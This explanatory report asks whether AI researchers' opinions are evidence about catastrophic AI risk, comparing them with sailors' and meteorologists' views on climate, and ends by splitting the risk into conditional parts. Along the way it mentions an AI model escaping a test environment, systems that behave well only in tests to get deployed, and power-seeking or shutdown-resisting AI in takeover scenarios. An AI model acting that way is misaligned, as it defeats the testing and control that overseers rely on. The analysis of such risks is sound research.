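# How much AI researchers' opinions tell us about AI risk, and the analogy to sailors' opinions on global warming

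## What the sailor analogy claims, and when an opinion counts as evidence

AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The main worry is about machines that outperform people at most intellectual work, including designing better machines. Such a machine might pursue a goal that its developers never intended, and almost any goal gives it some reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Mistakes in design or training could produce a machine like that, and so could malice. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, considers the deliberate construction of a dangerous system the strongest argument against the sceptics. Others think the whole subject is a fantasy. No such catastrophe has happened, so we can't calculate its probability from past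 cases, and any estimate has to rely on somebody's judgement.

People often treat someone's opinion on AI risk as evidence because that person makes AI for a living. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), policy leaders have tended to defer to the AI expert community, in which it includes computer scientists, technology leaders and think-tank researchers. In May 2023, many of the best-known people in the field signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that calls the danger a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

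A common objection to this deference is that asking AI researchers about AI risk is like asking sailors about global warming. Sailors know the sea well enough to stake their lives on that knowledge, but that doesn't mean they know how much carbon dioxide will raise the planet's average temperature by 2100.

### The argument inside the analogy

Written out as an argument, the analogy has two premises and a conclusion:

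1. Working with a system does not by itself teach a person the system's long-run effects on the world.
2. Most AI researchers have not studied AI risk.
3. So the opinions of most AI researchers on AI risk carry little information.

Yampolskiy makes nearly the same case under the heading "Wrong Experts". Most AI researchers specialise in one branch of the field, such as computer vision, and developing AI takes different skills from making it safe. Yampolskiy compares them to an expert on cement, who doesn't necessarily know where to put a building's emergency exits.

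The *Challenger* disaster appears to contradict the premise about working with a system. Before the space shuttle broke apart in 1986, Roger Boisjoly and fellow engineers predicted the failure of a system they had designed. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) recalls the case in a discussion of AI. It also cites the physicist Richard Feynman's finding that NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers he surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. The builders were the best judges in this case, but they were judging whether a part would work, which is the question that building expertise (skill and knowledge gained by making a system work) helps answer most directly. Sailors are likewise good judges of whether a hull will hold. The premise concerns effects much further removed from the work of building or running a system, and opinion surveys about the climate offer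 a way to test it.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, doubts that most people who answer surveys on AI risk are "performing a careful risk analysis". One could count how many researchers have studied the risk. Even if few have, the two premises don't quite establish the conclusion, because a sailor who has never studied the climate may still repeat what climatologists have found. The sailor's opinion then carries some of their information second-hand.

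People have mostly used the argument to reassure others about AI risk. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes the claim in a *Popular Science* article that genuine AI researchers, "people who grapple with making systems that work at all", were not worried about superintelligence. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) documents a stricter version, in which people who do not write code are unqualified to judge the risk at all. The sailor analogy is a reply to both. If building a system does not teach people about its long-run effects, then its builders' lack of worry should not reassure anyone.

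By 2026 many AI developers were no longer calm. That September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from very large amounts of data. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reported Coxon's warning that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of its race. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon added that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The US senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* that only a "moron" would not listen when the experts themselves were talking like this.

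This is the *Popular Science* argument in reverse, and the same objection applies. The science writer Ball (2026) raised it within days in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. When CNN asked for a scenario that ends in extinction, Coxon pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model had broken out of a test environment. Ball objects that anyone who reads the news could have told that story without inside knowledge. Ball adds that the problem "cuts both ways", and criticizes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for forecasting an end to all disease in a decade or so as strongly as those who predict doom. The article also claims that working in the industry makes people *less* reliable commentators. The sailor argument does not support this stronger claim, because it implies only that people who build AI are no more reliable than attentive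 outsiders. Showing that they are less reliable would require evidence of bias, which Ball illustrates with examples but does not measure.

Few writers apply the objection as evenly. Yampolskiy discounts AI researchers who doubt the risk, on the grounds that they have the wrong expertise, but in the same paper he cites open letters signed by thousands of "leading practitioners" as a demonstration of consensus. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* answers the claim that only coders may judge the risk by noting that several leaders of the field are worried. That is a fair reply to someone who already defers to coders, but it has no force for anyone who accepts the sailor argument.

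### Builders, safety specialists and forecasters

Journalists tend to call everyone in this dispute an "AI expert", though these people know quite different things. In this report, an AI researcher is someone who publishes on or builds AI systems, whether or not they have ever studied AI risk. An AI safety researcher works on understanding or reducing the dangers of AI systems. Forecasters are skilled at giving accurate probabilities for future events. They can demonstrate this skill in tournaments that score their predictions, and those with unusually good records are called superforecasters.

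The September 2026 warnings show why the labels matter. Coxon built models, so the doubts raised by the sailor analogy apply to Coxon in full. A day or so later, Paul Christiano warned publicly of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The headline of Chivers (2026) was *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, but Christiano has spent most of a career studying AI safety. The doubts therefore apply much less to Christiano, and a critic would need another reason to discount the warning.

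One such ground is that studying a danger does not make a person good at estimating its probability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 specialists, acknowledges this. Its organisers wanted people who could tell 24 kinds of AI risk apart, which generalist forecasters could not do, and accepted that the specialists' probabilities might be less well calibrated. (When a well-calibrated person gives events a 10% chance, about 10% of them happen.) The sailor analogy therefore fits AI risk imperfectly, because it relies on there being a clear expert to ask instead, as the climatologist is for global warming. Safety researchers know the subject and forecasters have records of accurate prediction, but it is not obvious that either group can fill that role for AI risk.

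### What makes an opinion informative

The conclusion that an opinion carries "little information" needs an exact meaning, and probability theory has one. The likelihood ratio of a statement is how probable the statement is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. To update a belief, express it as odds (50% is odds of 1 to 1) and multiply:

odds after hearing the statement = odds before × likelihood ratio

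In an invented example, a sailor says "no warming" with probability 0.45 if the planet is warming and 0.50 if it is not, a ratio of 0.9. A listener who started at 50% for warming and hears the sailor say this now has odds of 0.9 to 1, or about 47%. A climatologist says "no warming" with probability 0.03 if the planet is warming and 0.80 if it is not, a ratio of 0.0375. Hearing the climatologist say it instead would take the listener from 50% to about 4%.

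| Speaker and statement | Probability if warming | Probability if no warming | Likelihood ratio | Belief in warming, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor: "no warming" | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 47% |
| Sailor: "warming" | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 52% |
| Climatologist: "no warming" | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.0375 | 4% |
| Climatologist: "warming" | 0.97 | 0.20 | 4.85 | 83% |

The sailor's opinion barely changes the listener's belief in either direction, so the analogy is a reason to discount alarming opinions as much as reassuring ones. An opinion is uninformative if its likelihood ratio is near 1, even if it is correct. Someone who answers "warming" whatever the thermometers show is correct in a warming world, but their answer still has a ratio of exactly 1. An adviser who always gave the opposite of the climatologist's answer would be wrong most of the time but very useful, because hearing "no warming"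 from that adviser should raise a 50% belief in warming to about 83%.

A researcher's opinion is evidence about AI risk to the extent that it would have been different if the danger were different. *Facing ai extinction* (2023), an AI researcher's article in *New Scientist*, describes how its author came to reinterpret colleagues' lack of worry. Before 2012, the author knew the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but assumed that colleagues must have good reasons for not worrying. On that assumption, researchers would be calm mainly if AI were safe. Ten years in the field suggested instead that most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, after several waves of hype had come to nothing. People who are calm for that reason would also be calm if AI were dangerous, so their calm has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little evidence of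 safety.

A warning also has a ratio near 1 if it comes from someone who entered the field out of fear of AI and would sound the alarm whatever the evidence showed. The ratio depends on the claim as well as the speaker. Ball dismisses the industry's prophets but relies on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell to explain how the OpenAI model got out. She says the engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and left a route to the internet. Ball is being consistent, because a computer scientist can be expected to know why a test environment leaked.

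### Kruel's interviews and the first round of the dispute

People were already arguing about whose opinion on AI risk counts well over a decade before the current alarm. In 2009 a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's scientific society, reported overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion" (AI designing ever better AI) and about large-scale loss of control. In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who had no academic affiliation, began emailing researchers to ask what they thought. He published their answers on LessWrong, a community blog where many readers took AI risk seriously, in a series that ran until 2013 (Gyrodiot, 2020, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*).

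AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviewees. Twenty of them gave full sets of dates for AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Their median answers were a 10% chance by 2025, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2070. Kruel also asked for the probability of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI", meaning a general AI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved safe. The question assumed that such an AI would exist, and most respondents still found extinction implausible. Brandon Rohrer answered below 1% and Tim Finin 0.001. Pat Hayes answered "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Michael Dyer called the loss of human dominance a foregone conclusion and was unsure only about extinction, so he would have given a high probability if the question had been about losing control. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, offered "maybe 5%, maybe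 50%", doubted that anybody had a good estimate, and named AI as the century's leading risk.

Hayes also argued that a manufactured system would have no ambition or lust for power unless people set out to build those in, and that nobody had demonstrated useful self-modification. A reader can weigh these reasons without considering who gave them. But a philosopher with no experience of building AI could also have made the point about ambition, so Ball's complaint about Coxon applies here too.

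Some of the people Kruel approached applied the sailor objection to themselves. One fully supported collecting probabilities, but only from people well informed about the subject, and admitted to not being one of them. Another said the subject was outside their main expertise and suggested a colleague.

The sharpest reply on LessWrong was that Kruel had asked the wrong people. The critic argued that narrow AI, which performs one task such as recognising faces, and general AI are different subjects with misleadingly similar names, and that experts are notorious for overestimating how far their expertise extends. The sample was mixed. AI Impacts sorted 27 of the participants and found 10 researchers on general AI, 13 other AI researchers, a futurist and three people who were none of these. *interview series on risks from ai*, a full list of the interviews, includes the mathematician Timothy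 Gowers. The reply is much weaker as an argument about today's researchers, since the leading companies now build general-purpose systems and people like Coxon train them. The sailor argument still applies to these researchers, because making a general system is also different from knowing what it will do to the world.

The analogy leaves out that AI researchers' opinions can affect the risk itself, whereas sailors' beliefs about warming have no comparable effect on the climate. In a second exchange, one reader argued that if these researchers were the relevant ones, their calm was bad news, since people who deny a threat do little to prevent it. Another reader objected that one cannot be depressed both by "we are all going to die" and by "everything is going to be fine". The objection rests on a theorem that the average of one's possible beliefs after hearing an answer, weighted by the probability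 of each answer, must equal one's belief beforehand. (The sailor's 47% and 52% average back to 50% when weighted this way.) The first reader's position was consistent with the theorem, because that reader had also said that an admission of danger would have been encouraging. An AI researcher's opinion can be both evidence about the danger and a cause of how much care the builders take, and these two effects can change the estimated risk in opposite directions.

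When one reader suggested that taxi drivers would make better predictions, another defended Kruel's interviews as an attitudes survey, meant to find out what mainstream academics thought and not whether they were right. Kruel's email supports this reading, since it described the aim as estimating "academic awareness and perception" of the risk. But elsewhere on the site, a participant treated attitudes as evidence about the risk by asking why everyone approached had either disagreed or carried on working on AI, even those who probably knew the arguments.

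Organisers of much larger surveys now defend their work in similar terms. Karanam, describing a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most, says the answers are valuable for what they show about risk perceptions, not for their "predictive power". Attitudes have clearly shifted since Kruel's day. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, although this is a policy preference and not a probability of catastrophe.

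Katja Grace, who has led four large surveys of AI researchers, goes further in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Grace grants that researchers' guesses are probably not reliable forecasts. But people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried, which would be a strong reason for the public to feel reassured if it were true. The surveys show that it is false. This is a good reply to someone who felt safe because they thought researchers weren't worried. It also commits Grace to treating researchers' opinions as evidence about the risk itself, because if a universal lack of worry would have been strong evidence of safety, then worry must be at least some evidence of danger. Someone who accepts the sailor argument has to reject both inferences. For that person, the surveys correct a mistake about what AI researchers think but leave the estimate of the risk roughly unchanged.

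## Test the analogy: what sailors and other neighbouring professions know about the climate

The sailor analogy assumes that a life at sea teaches people little about global warming, and this assumption can be checked. Sailors' logbooks are part of the evidence for warming, and researchers have surveyed several professions closer to climate science than sailing is.

### What a sailor sees and what a climatologist needs

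A sailor sees the weather, the waves and the ice in one place at one time. Someone who has sailed the same route for thirty years may notice that a strait now freezes later. Global warming, though, is a change in the average temperature of the whole planet over many decades. Sippel, Kent and colleagues (2024), in *Early-twentieth-century cold bias in ocean surface temperature observations*, put the rise from the second half of the nineteenth century to 2011–2020 at about 1.1 °C, whereas sea temperature can differ by twenty degrees between two ports on a single voyage.

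To detect such a small change, climatologists compare each place with itself. *An observational record of global gridded near-surface air temperature change* (Morice, Berry and colleagues, 2025) describes a record that goes back to 1781. For each place and month, the researchers calculate how far the temperature departed from the local 1961–1990 average for that month, then average these departures across a global grid. In an invented example, one ship reads 18.4 °C where the July average is 18.0 °C, and another, far to the north, reads 2.4 °C where the July average is 2.0 °C. Both contribute a departure of +0.4 °C. The two crews would disagree about whether the day was warm, and without the averages they could not know that both readings were above normal.

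Even if sailors knew that average temperatures were rising, they couldn't tell why from what they see on deck. The American Meteorological Society (AMS), the professional body for weather and climate scientists in the United States, defines climate change as a systematic change in long-term statistics that lasts several decades or longer. The cause may be the sun, the Earth's orbit, the climate's own internal processes or human activity, and telling these apart takes physics. Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat that the ground and sea radiate back towards space, so adding more of it warms the surface. It also cools the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, whereas a brighter sun would tend to warm both.

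### Sailors as witnesses

Sailors have supplied much of the evidence about the climate. Oceans cover about 70% of the planet, and for most of the record only ships could measure them. East India Company crews often noted temperature and air pressure in the late eighteenth century, according to Nông nghiệp và Môi trường (2025). Coverage is poor for the 1860s and 1870s, so volunteers and scientists are copying measurements from naval logbooks. The University of Reading's *Historic warships to be raided for missing climate data* describes logbooks from British, Dutch and American ships that fought Japanese forces for control of the Shimonoseki Strait.

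These readings need correcting before anyone can use them. Until the Second World War, sailors usually measured the sea's temperature by hauling up a bucket of water and putting a thermometer in it. Around the end of the nineteenth century they switched from wooden buckets to canvas ones, which insulate badly, and evaporation cooled the water while the sailor waited for the thermometer to settle. ECO Magazine's *NOC Scientists Solve Early 20th Century Cold Anomaly Mystery* explains that different nations also told their crews to wait for different lengths of time. Later crews measured the water drawn into the ship's engine room, which introduced other errors. A climatologist who combined the bucket and engine-room readings without correcting them would mistake the change of equipment for a change in sea temperature.

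Climatologists adjust for all this, but crews often didn't record which bucket they used. Sippel and colleagues showed that the existing adjustments were inadequate. They estimated the planet's temperature once from land readings and once from ocean readings, using a statistical method trained on climate simulations to fill gaps in the data. The two estimates agreed very well except between about 1900 and 1930, when the ocean estimate was about 0.26 °C colder on average. They then looked for a natural explanation, but the difference was well outside the natural variation in 602 simulations. The eruption of Krakatoa in 1883 had cooled the planet, but its effect could not have lasted for decades at the sea surface. Natural archives of past temperature also supported the land readings. The error doesn't change the total warming since the nineteenth century, but it had made the warming between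 1910 and 1940 look faster than it was.

Sailors could not have found this error by reading the thermometer more carefully. Adding more ships with the same canvas buckets would not have removed it either, because averaging cancels only the errors that people do not share. Similarly, polling more people does not remove an error they all make.

A court distinguishes between what a witness saw and what the witness concludes. A passer-by can testify that a car went through a red light, but the court usually wants an engineer to say whether the brakes had failed. A sailor's log entry is like the passer-by's testimony. A reading of 12 °C is much more likely if the water was near 12 °C than if it was at 20 °C, so the entry has a very high likelihood ratio for a claim about the temperature of that patch of sea, whatever the sailor thinks about global warming.

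AI researchers are witnesses too. They see how models behave in tests that nobody outside the company has heard of, and they hear what their colleagues say in private. Coxon's warning, for example, was good testimony about what people who build AI believe. But Coxon could not observe at Anthropic whether AI will kill everyone. That is a conclusion, and a listener can accept the testimony and still ask for separate grounds for it.

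Katja Grace drew a similar line in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?* Grace wrote that it would be "truly shocking" to be right against machine-learning researchers about the state of the art, or about how easily someone could extend it, and moved towards thinking that general AI was further away. But Grace also suspected that the researchers had misread the disagreement. Many of them take for granted that nobody should worry about a danger decades before it is likely to arrive, so they assume that anyone who is worried must expect it soon. How early to prepare for a danger isn't something people learn by training models. (How easily the state of the art can improve is already partly a forecast, so Grace's line is less sharp than the one between a thermometer reading and a theory of the climate.)

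Testimony about AI also needs a note like the one about the bucket. Testimony about the OpenAI model that got out of its test environment, for example, should include whether the usual safeguards were on.

### What neighbouring professions believe about warming

Weather forecasters and geologists are a harder test of the sailor argument than sailors are, because they have scientific training, and forecasters work with the atmosphere every day. If people learned a system's long-run behaviour by working with it, forecasters should have been among the first to know about global warming.

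In the best-known survey, from 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman of the University of Illinois at Chicago asked 3,146 Earth scientists whether human activity is "a significant contributing factor" in changing global temperatures. Among climate scientists who published mainly on climate change, 97% said yes, compared with 64% of meteorologists and 47% of economic geologists, who study deposits such as ores, oil and gas. Mongabay's *97% of climatologists say global warming is occurring and caused by humans* (2009) compares these results with a poll that put the American public at 58%. On these numbers, economic geologists were less likely to agree than the public. Doran called their answer "not too surprising" but found the meteorologists' "very interesting".

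Only 36 meteorologists took part, though, so allowing for chance alone, the figure for the whole profession could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 78%. Stenhouse, Maibach and colleagues (2014) had a much better sample in *Meteorologists’ Views About Global Warming*. They emailed the AMS's professional members from December 2011 and received 1,854 replies. They also asked a stricter question, whether the warming of the past 150 years was *mostly* caused by humans, and again found that agreement depended heavily on what people had studied.

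| Survey and claim | Group | Number of people | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doran and Zimmerman, 2009: human activity is a significant contributing factor | Climate scientists publishing mainly on climate | 77 | 97% |
| | All Earth scientists | 3,146 | 82% |
| | Meteorologists | 36 | 64% |
| | Economic geologists | 103 | 47% |
| Stenhouse and colleagues: warming over the past 150 years is mostly human in origin | Climate scientists publishing mainly on climate | 124 | 78% |
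| | All members who answered | 1,821 | 52% |
| | Meteorologists and atmospheric scientists with no recent publications | 641 | 35% |

The 52% figure helped give meteorologists a reputation as climate sceptics, which Undark (2016) considers unfair. James Taylor of the Heartland Institute, a think tank that opposes the mainstream view of climate change, used the survey as evidence against a scientific consensus. Neil Stenhouse replied, in Skeptical Science's *Climate Scientists and Meteorologists, Apples and Oranges*, that agreement looks low only if you include people who are not climate experts. The same reply applies to anyone who quotes a survey of all AI researchers as the view of "the experts" on AI risk, provided that there is a distinct group of experts on AI risk.

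Only 7% of the non-publishing meteorologists said that the planet wasn't warming, and 9% put the warming down mostly to nature. A much larger group, 27%, said that scientists did not yet know enough to determine the cause. When the organisers wrote to the people who had given this answer, about half of those in the non-publishing group replied that human activity had contributed to the warming. Saying that scientists don't know enough yet is a claim about the state of a field. These meteorologists had not published in that field, and most of the people who had published in it disagreed with them. An AI researcher who says that nobody can know whether AI is dangerous is making the same kind of claim.

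Stenhouse and colleagues also used regression to estimate how strongly each factor was associated with members' answers, holding the others fixed. The strongest predictor was a member's belief about how many climate scientists accept human-caused warming. Political ideology came next, and expertise was weaker than both. This fits the idea that non-specialists mostly repeat what they think specialists believe, although people may instead guess at the consensus from their own views. The survey question most similar in form to one about AI risk asked members to predict how harmful warming would be over the next 100 years if nobody acted. Political ideology predicted answers to that question as well as perceived consensus did.

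People who learn experts' opinions second-hand can get them wrong. Perkins, Timm and colleagues (2020), in *Broadcast Meteorologists' Views on Climate Change*, surveyed American television weathercasters. In 2017 the weathercasters guessed, on average, that 78% of climate scientists think human-caused climate change is happening, when the true figure is well above 90%. That year, 95% of the weathercasters accepted that the climate was changing. Of those, 49% attributed the past 50 years' change mainly to people, 21% to people and nature about equally, and 21% mainly to nature. The weathercasters' views were much closer to climate scientists' views on whether the climate was changing than on why.

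### Objections to the climate surveys

Only 31% of the people invited to take part in Doran and Zimmerman's survey responded, as did 26% for the AMS survey and 22% for the 2017 survey of weathercasters. Stenhouse and colleagues point out that this could bias the result in either direction, since sceptical members might have stayed away because they felt marginalised or taken part because they wanted to be heard. The results also depended on the wording of the question. Among the AMS's publishing climate specialists, 78% said that warming was mostly human in origin, but 93% accepted that people had contributed to it. Six members wrote in to say they would have answered differently if the survey had asked about the past 50 years instead of the past 150, and the evidence of human influence is much stronger for the shorter period. Neither the low response rates nor the wording easily explains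 why specialists and non-specialists gave such different answers to the same question in the same survey.

The economist Richard Tol made a more basic complaint, that estimates of the consensus range from 7% to 100% depending on the group chosen. *Consensus on consensus* (Cook, Oreskes and colleagues, 2016) responded by sorting the surveys by expertise. It counts as experts only people who have published peer-reviewed research on climate science, and puts agreement among them at 90% to 100%. The 7% came from a group that an earlier study had selected because its members were unconvinced. Low estimates generally came from samples that included many non-specialists.

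This is a good answer to Tol, but it may be circular. If people who doubt human-caused warming rarely go into climate science, or have trouble publishing in it, agreement would rise with expertise even if the specialists were wrong. On its own, the table above shows only that people who study warming tend to believe in it. The climate case is stronger than that because it also has evidence that doesn't depend on anybody's opinion. ECO Magazine's *Record Greenhouse Gases, Sea Level, and Ocean Heat* reports that all five major global temperature datasets show 2015 to 2025 as the 11 warmest years on record.

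Perkins and colleagues warn against comparing weathercasters with climate scientists, because the two jobs have different motives and audiences, and a weathercaster may prefer views that please the public. This is a fair reason not to treat weathercasters as failed climatologists. It is also another reason to be cautious about relying on their opinions, since an opinion held to please an audience is better evidence about the audience than about the climate.

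### How neighbours' opinions change

Even a perfect survey would give only one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio. It would show how often meteorologists say that people are warming the planet when that is true. We can't survey meteorologists in a world where it is false, so the closest substitute is to check whether opinions changed as the evidence grew.

In 1991 Gallup asked 400 members of the American Meteorological Society and the American Geophysical Union whether human-induced greenhouse warming was now occurring, and 66% said yes. When other researchers put the same question to members of the two societies in 2007, 84% said yes. Both figures appear in a table compiled by Cook and colleagues. The table also shows, though they do not discuss it, that 67% of the 97 people in the 1991 poll who were doing research on global warming said yes. Specialists were then about as convinced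 as scientists in neighbouring fields, and the wide gap that Doran and Zimmerman found came later.

In 2019, Doran and new collaborators repeated the 2009 survey, inviting 10,929 geoscientists and receiving 2,780 replies (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021, *Consensus revisited*). Of those who replied, 91% agreed that the Earth is warming *mostly* because of human activity, a stronger claim than the one in the original survey. Among 153 climate experts whose publications the team had checked, the figure was 98.7%. Agreement had risen from 64% to 91% among meteorologists and from 47% to 84% among economic geologists, according to LSU's *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved*. The 2009 figure for meteorologists was shaky, but chance can't plausibly explain the large rise among economic geologists.

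The evidence therefore mostly supports the first premise of the sailor argument. Daily work with the atmosphere did not by itself tell forecasters what was happening to the climate, and for years they lagged behind the people who had studied it. The inference from this premise to the conclusion that non-specialists' opinions carry little information is weaker. By 2019, someone who knew nothing about climate science could have asked a random meteorologist and very probably heard the right answer. Even if the meteorologist had not worked it out, specialists had, and their findings had spread.

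### Where AI researchers differ from sailors

AI safety researchers have no counterpart to the temperature record, and no theory that predicts future systems' behaviour as well as radiation physics predicts the effect of carbon dioxide. A modern sailor can repeat what climate scientists have found, but an AI researcher who has not studied the risk has no reliable finding to repeat, so in that respect their opinion may be worth less than the sailor's.

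It also weakens the analogy as a rebuke. We know that a sceptical sailor is wrong because someone else has measured the answer, whereas nobody can mark an AI researcher's answer about extinction in the same way. Climate science around 1991 is a closer parallel than climate science today. A person who had polled the specialists then, found that a third of them wouldn't say yes, and concluded that there was nothing to worry about would have made a serious mistake. False alarms can also begin with divided specialists, however, so the parallel doesn't show that the worriers about AI are right. (What a listener should make of a split among experts is a separate problem.)

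The most obvious difference is that AI researchers build the systems in question, whereas the causes of global warming, such as power stations and car exhausts, lie almost entirely outside a sailor's work. At least part of the danger from AI would come from the systems themselves, for example from the goals that training gives them, and people who train such systems are better placed than outsiders to notice how they behave. AI researchers' opinions on AI risk therefore deserve more weight than sailors' opinions on warming. But this advantage covers only part of the risk, since a catastrophe would also depend on who uses the systems, how much power people hand over to them, and whether anyone could stop them.

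### Better comparisons

Oil engineers are one alternative. Like AI researchers, they make a product whose effects are in dispute, and knowing how to drill a well doesn't teach anyone how the atmosphere traps heat, so the core of the sailor argument still applies. They also have a financial interest in the answer, which is a separate reason to doubt their opinions. The answers from economic geologists, some of whom work for the fossil-fuel industry, suggest that this interest need not be decisive. In Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger*, John Cook, who helped to run the 2019 survey, took their change of mind as some evidence against the old saying that it is hard to get people to understand something when their salaries depend on not understanding it. But petrol warms the planet when it works as intended, whereas the main worry about AI is that a system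 will do something its makers did not intend. Judging whether a machine will malfunction is much closer to an engineer's job than judging how petrol affects the climate.

Nuclear engineers' views on reactor accidents fit that worry better. They design the reactors, and preventing meltdowns is a central part of their profession. Most people would rather hear a nuclear engineer's estimate of the danger than a climatologist's. If AI researchers were like nuclear engineers, deferring to them would be sensible. But nuclear engineers understand the physics of their reactors, and can estimate the risk from many years of records of how often pumps, valves and operators fail. AI researchers have no comparable record for systems more capable than any that exist, and such systems might form plans to prevent their operators from shutting them down, which a reactor doesn't do. The comparison also assumes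 that AI researchers have been trained in safety, while a premise of the sailor argument is that most of them haven't.

A milder comparison is with food science, where a sensible person with a question about dairy would trust a dairy specialist most, then other food scientists, then chemists in general. This improves on the sailor analogy by treating expertise as a matter of degree instead of dividing people into those who know and those who don't. Myers and colleagues measured expertise both ways and found that agreement generally rose with the degree of expertise. But a dairy scientist who predicts that a cheese will spoil can soon check whether it did. AI safety specialists have studied AI catastrophe more than AI researchers in general have, but without any of that feedback.

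The weather forecaster is probably the best single stand-in for an AI researcher, and forecasters' opinions on the climate have actually been collected. Forecasters understand much of the physics behind the climate, and they learn every day whether yesterday's forecast was right. AI researchers also get quick, reliable feedback on whether a system works, but almost none on what such systems will do to the world in twenty years. Both groups know far more than sailors, but can easily mistake skill at short-range questions for skill at long-range ones. Forecasters don't make the weather, so the comparison leaves out what AI researchers learn by building their systems. It also flatters AI researchers, because forecasters can ask climatologists about the next century, while AI researchers have no equivalent experts to ask. By 2019, most American and Canadian meteorologists in universities and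 research institutes had evidently accepted the climatologists' answer.

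## Divide the risk question and ask who knows about each part

AI researchers have no counterpart to the climatologist, partly because "How risky is AI?" is really several questions, and no profession studies them all. A catastrophe depends on at least five things:

1. how soon very capable systems arrive
2. whether they pursue harmful aims, or people use them to do harm
3. whether tests and safeguards catch this in time
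4. whether companies and states deploy the systems anyway
5. whether anyone can undo the damage

The philosopher Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splits the fear of an AI takeover into a similar chain of claims. Some AI researchers divide the question too. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems, asks readers of his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* for four probabilities instead of one, and says that answering takes a background in several fields, "not just in AI".

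### What building AI teaches about each part

AI researchers know most about how soon very capable systems will arrive. They can see which ideas worked last year and what the next model can already do. ChatGPT and GPT-4, for example, led Bengio to cut his estimate of the time until superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. But the date also depends on how long investors keep paying, whether power companies can supply enough electricity to data centres, and whether a war interrupts the supply of chips. Economists and energy analysts know more about those things. Knowing how a system works also doesn't guarantee a good forecast of when a better one will arrive.

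Harm can come from an AI system's own aims or from its users. People who train models know that training can produce habits nobody asked for. But most of them work on making models more useful, and an AI safety researcher who designs experiments to identify a model's aims will usually know more about them. Misuse is mainly a question about people. Bengio draws on the history of genocides, wars and arms races to explain why anyone would tell a computer to destroy humanity. A historian or a specialist in terrorism could say much more about how many people want mass destruction and what usually stops them.

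AI companies constantly test their own models, so their staff know what the tests contain, but it is harder to know what a passed test proves. Carlsmith argues that even a reckless company won't knowingly release a system that is obviously misbehaving, so the dangerous failures are the ones that testing misses. After release, a system may face situations that nobody thought to test. It may also behave well in tests because it has worked out that good behaviour will get it deployed. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore treats "situational awareness" as a separate claim to check, defining it as a system's awareness that it is an AI and of whether it is in training or in use.

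Other industries have long dealt with misleading tests. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train at high speed into a flask built to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told television viewers that if this didn't convince them, nothing would. Critics with engineering knowledge noticed that there were no rails beyond the point of impact, where they might have pierced the flask, and that the wagon under it had no wheels to dig into the ground. Security specialists, whose job is to break into systems, are similarly suspicious of AI tests.

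Researchers learn much less from building AI about whether companies and states will deploy a system they have reason to fear. Carlsmith lists the incentives to deploy one as profit, power, prestige, scientific excitement and the fear that a rival will do it first. He also compares the problem to carbon emissions, since a company that deploys a dangerous system keeps the profit while everyone shares the risk. In his main illustration, scientists breed chimpanzees that are much smarter than people and would seize power if they got the chance. The chimps can design a vaccine in a pandemic or help someone win a senate race, so people give them more and more influence, and anyone who refuses to do so falls behind.

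The evidence on whether this is realistic concerns how organisations behave under competition, and it is mixed. People can judge it without knowing how the scientists bred the chimps. Carlsmith points out that drug companies also race to be first, yet they haven't raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because of regulation, legal liability and market pressure. Economists, lawyers and political scientists are better placed than AI researchers to judge whether those pressures would work on AI companies. An AI researcher can still provide useful evidence about one company, such as whether managers shortened a test to meet a deadline.

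AI researchers can say whether it is possible to shut down every copy of a system after something has gone wrong. They have no special knowledge of how fast a country could restore its power grid or contain an engineered disease. Emergency planners, epidemiologists and military strategists know more about this, but their experience comes from human enemies or from disasters that involved no enemy. Bengio notes that society developed its defences against humans, and that nobody knows how well those defences would work against a stronger intelligence.

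### How far one expert can move the total

Suppose, as an invented example, that you give a 90% chance that very capable systems arrive by 2060. If they do, you think there is a 30% chance that one of them has harmful aims or that somebody uses one to cause a catastrophe. If that happens, there is a 40% chance that tests and safeguards fail to stop it, and if they fail, a 50% chance that nobody can undo the damage. Each probability is conditional, which means that it assumes the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying them gives the chance of a catastrophe:

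0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 5.4%

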